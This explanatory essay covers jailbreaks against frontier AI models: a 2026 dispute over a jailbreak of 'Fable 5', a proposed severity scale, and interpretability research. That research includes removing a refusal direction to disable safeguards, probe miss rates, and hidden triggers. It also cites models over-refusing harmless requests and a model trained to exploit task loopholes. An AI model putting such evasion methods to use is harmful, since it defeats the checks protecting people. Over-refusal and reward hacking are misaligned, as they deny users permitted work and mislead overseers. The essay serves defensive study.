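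Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and largely agreed. By her account, the researchers tested code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test the repairs. She considers this normal defensive work and argues that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

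The government had reasons for concern beyond Amazon's report. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. SiliconANGLE also quotes Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, whose team developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that extracted malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task in which the model used tools. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. His description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that all jailbreaks reported by 30 June were minor, and outsiders would have to see the model's answers to judge.

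Politics also played a part. Willison cites an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough to resolve the dispute. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and automated weapons.

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the classifier that now blocks nearly all uses of the technique. On 26 June the government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, over 100 US companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with US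 interests.

The technical account comes largely from Anthropic. The company ran the tests in which weaker models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, matched Fable 5's results. In its post, the company also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, though she says the company is not paying her.

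The suspension cut the time during which anyone could use the technique on Fable 5 from about three weeks to about three days, if Anthropic would otherwise have taken equally long to patch it. This achieved very little if weaker models could do the same things. All users lost access for 19 days, and the MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies lost the model overnight. The new classifier's additional false alarms are a continuing drawback.

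But the officials had to decide about the technique before these tests were complete, and they could not easily judge how severe it was. Anthropic acknowledges that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

### Rating a jailbreak

To fill this gap, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began to develop a common scale. The draft uses four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
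- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one before. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if no patch is likely soon, but may not lower it. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also opened a reporting programme for researchers and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

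The rating depends on when the reviewer assigns it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would rate CJS-0. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique seems to belong at that level too.

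This rule helps developers avoid wasting effort on harmless findings, but it has a weakness when other models are insecure, as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in FAR.AI's tests. If attackers can already get dangerous help from a less secure model, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that provides the same help adds little and scores low. Every developer could then rate its own jailbreaks as minor while the help remained available from all of them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all developers, consisting of defences some already use.

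The industry had not settled on a scale for rating jailbreaks by the autumn. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It resembles CVSS, the scoring system for flaws in conventional software, and covers capability gains, scope and ease of use.

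## What better interpretability would change

Red teams, bounty programmes and reporting channels find jailbreaks by trying prompts and reading the answers. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, could add a second method. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers who could look inside their models "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks".

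He argues that nobody can say in detail why a model does what it does, because its internal mechanisms emerge during training and nobody designs them. There are a huge number of ways to trick a model, and people can currently find them only by trial and error. Someone who understood the mechanisms might not need trial and error. They could also work out what dangerous knowledge a model has and set limits on the errors it can make.

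Amodei gives evidence that researchers understand models better than they used to, but little evidence that this understanding leads to complete protection, and he admits that a gap remains between theory and practical value. He wants a "brain scan" that has a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, which is a more modest goal than blocking every jailbreak. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". This would help a lot, but an attacker could still succeed by exploiting a single problem that the scan missed.

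Interpretability will probably remain one imperfect safeguard among several. Existing tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. A model seems to contain many special cases and partly learned patterns alongside its tidy mechanisms. Researchers who find no dangerous mechanism may therefore have missed one. A very capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the tools cannot interpret.

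Both sides agree that interpretability helps, but they disagree about whether it could ever justify confidence that a model has no serious vulnerabilities left. A developer would need that confidence to stop planning for incidents. Explaining a known jailbreak requires much less. Detecting attacks during use is more ambitious, followed by finding unknown failures and then proving a limit on failures.

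### Explaining a known failure

While a model processes a token, its activations form a list of several thousand numbers. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared the average activations:

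r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

They calculated this difference at every layer and at several positions after the instruction, then kept the direction that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

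The finding helps explain an attack described earlier, in which adding a meaningless string to the end of a forbidden request makes the model answer the request. In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues found that such strings keep the refusal direction from spreading to later tokens. Ordinary testing can show that a string works, but not which step of the computation it disrupts. However, the explanation came after the attack, and developers cannot use it directly to identify other strings that would work.

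Refusal is also less simple than the paper's title suggests, because some models can still refuse after losing the direction, depending on what else is in the prompt. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from the models and tested them on 159 harmful requests. The altered Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights complied with 62.9% of the requests when given no other instructions, but only 4.4% when given its default instructions, which include safety guidelines. The default instructions made little difference for the Qwen models.

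In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later studied other kinds of refusal, such as declining a question that is missing information or a request for something the model cannot do. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the model they examined most closely, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. Removing the safety direction from a model's activations stopped most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons.

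Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. Strengthening a model's refusal direction is therefore a poor repair, because it makes the model more cautious about everything, when the model needs to become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Joad and colleagues studied three models with seven to nine billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

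A jailbreak can suppress a model's refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's internal representations. If these findings hold widely, a developer could check the model's representation of harm even after an attacker has got past its refusals.

### Why unrelated words might hide a harmful one

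Different jailbreaks may have a common cause in how models store concepts. Amodei recounts that Anthropic's researchers examined single neurons (the units that make up a network) and found that most respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons because concepts can share neurons, which is called superposition.

Superposition is one proposed cause of weakness to attacks, and a small example shows how it could work. Suppose a model has to represent three concepts with only two numbers. It can use three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

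poison = (1, 0)

gardening = (−0.5, 0.87)

opera = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about poison alone gives (1, 0), which a later part of the model can recognise. A text that combines poison, gardening and opera gives (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them, so the model no longer detects the poison. This works well as long as people rarely write such texts, but an attacker can write one deliberately.

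Real models have thousands of dimensions, and their calculations can suppress small overlaps, so the cancellation would probably be partial. But they also have far more concepts to combine. If superposition does cause some vulnerabilities, a developer who removed it might end up with a less capable model, because superposition also lets a model learn so much.

Superposition is unlikely to explain every jailbreak. *PAST2HARM* attributed the effect of the past tense to training data in which harmful requests are usually in the present tense. A model trained on such data could have this weakness even if every concept had its own neuron.

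### Detecting attacks with probes

A developer can use a model's activations without fully understanding them. The probe that checked the charity administrator's request is an example. In its simplest form, it gives each token a score:

s(t) = w · x(t) + b

Here x(t) is the model's list of activations at token t, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers run the model on prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless", save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Training the probe doesn't change the model's own weights. When the probe is used, the system combines the scores of all the tokens and acts if the result exceeds a threshold.

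Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an open-weight Google model with 27 billion weights. A probe that reads all of its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

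The way a probe combines its token scores can matter more than the scores themselves. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of ten tokens that score 5 each, while all the others score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that uses the average classifies the prompt as harmless. A probe that averages every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result gets 5 and flags it.

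*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of this effect using probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares a simple averaging probe; the more elaborate probe the researchers selected, which scores stretches of ten tokens; and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to classify the prompts.

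| Prompts | Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long harmless prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks within very long prompts | Misses | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
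| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Published jailbreaks | Misses | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Newly disguised attacks | Misses | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack within a very long prompt. The selected probe caught nearly all of them, although the researchers had trained it only on shorter prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe did better than Gemini on published jailbreaks but much worse on newly disguised attacks. No method was best on every kind of prompt, so a single test set is not enough to judge a probe.

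When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. Suppose 100 of every ten million prompts ask for help with a cyberattack. At the table's rates for ordinary coding requests and short attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the attacks and also flag about 70,000 harmless prompts, so only one flagged prompt in 770 would be an attack. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by a formula that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

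A second check can remove many of the false alarms. The researchers used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. These comparisons are very uncertain, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since started using probes of this kind on Gemini.

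### Probes in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's probes also score the model's answer as it is generated, which makes training harder. Each training label comes from another classifier and describes a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If two conversations begin with the same chemistry question and only one goes on to discuss a weapon, a naive method would teach the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe rated harm as most likely. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm.

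Researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, almost as rarely as with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The conversations were saved ones, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

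A probe and a classifier together worked better than either alone, and better than two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the pair making fewer of the same errors, since their verdicts were less closely correlated than those of the two classifiers. In the earlier formula for layered safeguards, c was the share of attacks that get past every layer because of a common weakness. Adding a probe seems to reduce c because it uses the model's internal state, while a classifier uses the text.

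In December 2025, Anthropic ran the combined system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of requests. The system needed 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous safeguard.

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. It took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

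The cost saving is much clearer than the gain in security. Earlier red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous safeguard. At that rate, one would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and if discoveries are independent, there is a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system may be more robust, but the difference could also come from luck or from the tests' different models and reward schemes. For an intermediate version without a probe, paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

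Attackers can evade probes too, and Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Probes avoid one theoretical obstacle that filters face. Ball and colleagues proved that a filter much faster than its model may be unable to read an instruction hidden in a puzzle. If the model solves the puzzle, however, the solution must influence its activations, and a probe might detect it there if someone has trained the probe to recognise it.

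A probe shrinks the deployed system's set of vulnerabilities, V*, but leaves the model's own set, V, unchanged. Because it learns from examples, it may also fail on unfamiliar attacks, as other filters do. It therefore only partly helps a developer who wants to fix a vulnerability before anyone has demonstrated it.

### Finding failures that nobody has seen

To find new vulnerabilities from a model's internals, researchers would have to examine a mechanism and predict which inputs will make it fail. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) took a step toward this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights.

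The researchers studied a very narrow task, which was to complete a three-letter acronym. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should continue with "O". GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find out which heads matter for this task, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a prompt that had a different third word. If the model then did much worse, the head was important. Three heads accounted for most of the effect, apparently by finding the third word and copying its first letter.

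The researchers then used an automated search to find third words that made the model choose the wrong letter, and collected 1,000 such failures. Words beginning with A and S appeared in these failures far more often than in the original word list. To find the source of the errors, the researchers calculated how much each head contributed to the score of each letter:

contribution to letter k = u(k) · h

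Here h is the head's output, and u(k) is the list of weights the model uses to convert its final activations into a score for the letter k. One of the three heads was mainly responsible. It tended to push the model towards Q when the correct letter was A or S.

This diagnosis is much more specific than one a tester could get from wrong answers alone, and the whole study ran on a laptop's graphics processor. But the researchers found the failures by searching for inputs and then used interpretability to locate the cause, rather than examining the head first and predicting that it would confuse A with Q. They left methods of repairing the weakness to future work.

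This approach is hard to extend to a commercial model. An acronym has one correct answer, and the researchers could list all the capital letters. There is no such list of the outputs that would help with a cyberattack, and many mechanisms may contribute to them. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts, called features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He believes even a small model may contain a billion or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the features. It had also traced only a small number of circuits, which are groups of features that work together, although Amodei expects each model to have millions.

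Amodei describes a more realistic test of interpretability, in which one team deliberately trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew the model had a flaw, and they were looking for a general tendency. A developer checking a new model for jailbreaks does not know how many there are, and may be looking for a failure that only a few unusual prompts trigger.

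*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes two further obstacles. Some interpretability studies cover only toy examples, so their findings may not apply to other models and tasks. Also, only very skilled people can currently use interpretability methods to look for weaknesses. Automation may help with the second obstacle. Anthropic already uses AI systems to label features, and its researchers are working on ways to find circuits automatically.

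Developers' practice in 2026 suggests that they cannot yet find jailbreaks by inspecting a model's weights. OpenAI relied on its long automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic learned of the Fable 5 technique from Amazon's researchers. A company that could reliably find such weaknesses this way would have less need for automated searches or outside researchers.

### Proving a limit on failures

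Understanding a model could also make it possible to prove things about inputs that nobody has tried. There are too many prompts for a proof to check each one separately, but a proof that uses the structure of the model's computation can be much shorter. Researchers call this a compact proof.

As an example, imagine a model that gives a forbidden answer only if a certain internal total exceeds 10. Suppose researchers discover that each token in the prompt adds a fixed amount to this total, regardless of its position and of the other tokens. They check all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and find that none adds more than 0.4. For a prompt of 20 tokens, the total is then at most

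20 × 0.4 = 8

It took only 100,000 checks to prove that none of the 10^100 possible prompts of this length produces the forbidden answer. Unlike a clean test on a random sample, the proof also holds for prompts that an attacker chooses.

The proof depends on how accurate the explanation is. Suppose the real contribution of a token can exceed the researchers' figure by up to 0.2, because of small effects they have not explained. The limit becomes

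20 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 12

This is above 10, so the proof fails even if the model never produces the forbidden answer. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the unexplained effects alone could add 400. Researchers can reduce the error by describing the model in more detail, but this makes the proof longer. If they have to describe every interaction separately, they again have more cases than they can check.

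Tokens in a real language model do affect one another, because attention heads combine information from different tokens, so the example leaves out most of what makes the problem hard. *Science of Safe AI* cites collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft as a case in which researchers can formally check what a network does, but says that strong bounds for language models are difficult to achieve in practice. A better explanation of the model would also not solve the earlier problem of defining harm exactly.

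Where no proof is possible, a developer can instead estimate how likely rare outputs are, but these estimates do not hold if an attacker chooses the inputs.

### If interpretability succeeded completely

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues gave three reasons why the attack surface is impossible to approximate. The first, that internal analysis takes a lot of resources and explains little, would no longer apply if researchers could one day explain everything a language model computes.

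Companies that build on somebody else's model usually have little or no access to its internals, and better interpretability would not change that. The model's developer could share its findings, but its customers would have to trust them or rely on an independent examiner with access to the weights. Outsiders already have this access to open-weight models, so a better method would help them immediately.

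The third reason was that nobody knows beforehand how much the guardrails will cover. Someone who completely understood the model would know how it responds to every combination of inputs, but not what a customer's software does with the output or which tools the customer will add next year.

Complete understanding would most affect the first two of the six sources of change, the knowledge of V and the effort needed to search it. K(t), the part of V that people have identified, could grow without anyone sending the model a prompt. In the best case, a developer would learn before release which kinds of prompt are dangerous and why.

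Researchers can understand a mechanism without knowing which inputs set it off. Experts know exactly how a cryptographic hash works, for example, but still cannot find an input that gives a chosen output. A model could contain a hidden behaviour with a trigger protected in this way. Researchers who understood the model would see that the behaviour was there but could not work out the trigger. They might still be able to remove the mechanism, which would fix the vulnerability in advance without anyone knowing the prompt.

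Complete understanding of a model would also help testers find vulnerabilities that depend on conversations and memory. At present, a tester has to guess what an agent's notes will contain in six months. If researchers knew how the model responds to any combination of request and notes, they could identify the dangerous combinations in advance. The combinations that actually occur would still depend on the users.

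If the developer trains the model further, researchers have to examine it again. Some findings would probably carry over, since Chang and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining shared about three-quarters of their vulnerabilities, but the other vulnerabilities could be new. Interpretability could keep up only if researchers could repeat the analysis quickly and cheaply enough. The owner of a fine-tuned copy would have to repeat it too.

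The other two sources of change lie outside the model. A company that connects its assistant to a payment system gives attackers new options, even if the model's developer understands every weight. The specification S, which defines unacceptable output, records a human decision. Researchers can find out that a model will help to test passwords, but they cannot use interpretability to decide whether it should. *Science of Safe AI* reports that the workshop's participants agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

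Missing context also limits what anyone can learn from a model's activations. Suppose the charity's administrator and an attacker send the same request for a script that tries a list of passwords, with the same instructions and no other information. The model computes its activations from its input and weights, so the activations would be the same for both people, apart from tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic. No probe, however good, could tell the two people apart. The provider would need other evidence, such as the account's history or proof that the person owns the website.

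### The same knowledge in an attacker's hands

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also use Arditi and colleagues' discovery to disable its refusals, with little effect on its other abilities and without needing any examples of harmful answers. The edited version of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model complied with 84.3% of the test requests, compared with 83.5% under an established method that tailors a separate attack to each request. The researchers concluded that the safety training of open-weight chat models was brittle, and they hoped their findings would inform decisions about releasing such models.

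*Science of Safe AI* predicts that this will become more common. An attacker who knows which mechanism to disrupt can design a prompt to do so instead of guessing, but defenders can use the same knowledge.

Whether better interpretability helps attackers or defenders more depends on who has the weights. The developer of a hosted model can study its internals, while most attackers see only its answers. Better interpretability should then favour the defender, as long as the weights remain secret and findings about open-weight models do not transfer too easily to the hosted one. The developer can also act on a discovery by retraining the model or adding a probe.

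Attackers can study the internals of an open-weight model as the developer can, edit their own copies and run them without any probes. Interpretability would therefore be most useful before such a model is released, for instance to check whether data filtering has kept the model from learning a dangerous subject. If a model never learned how to grow a pathogen, an attacker who disables its refusals still can't get the instructions from its weights.
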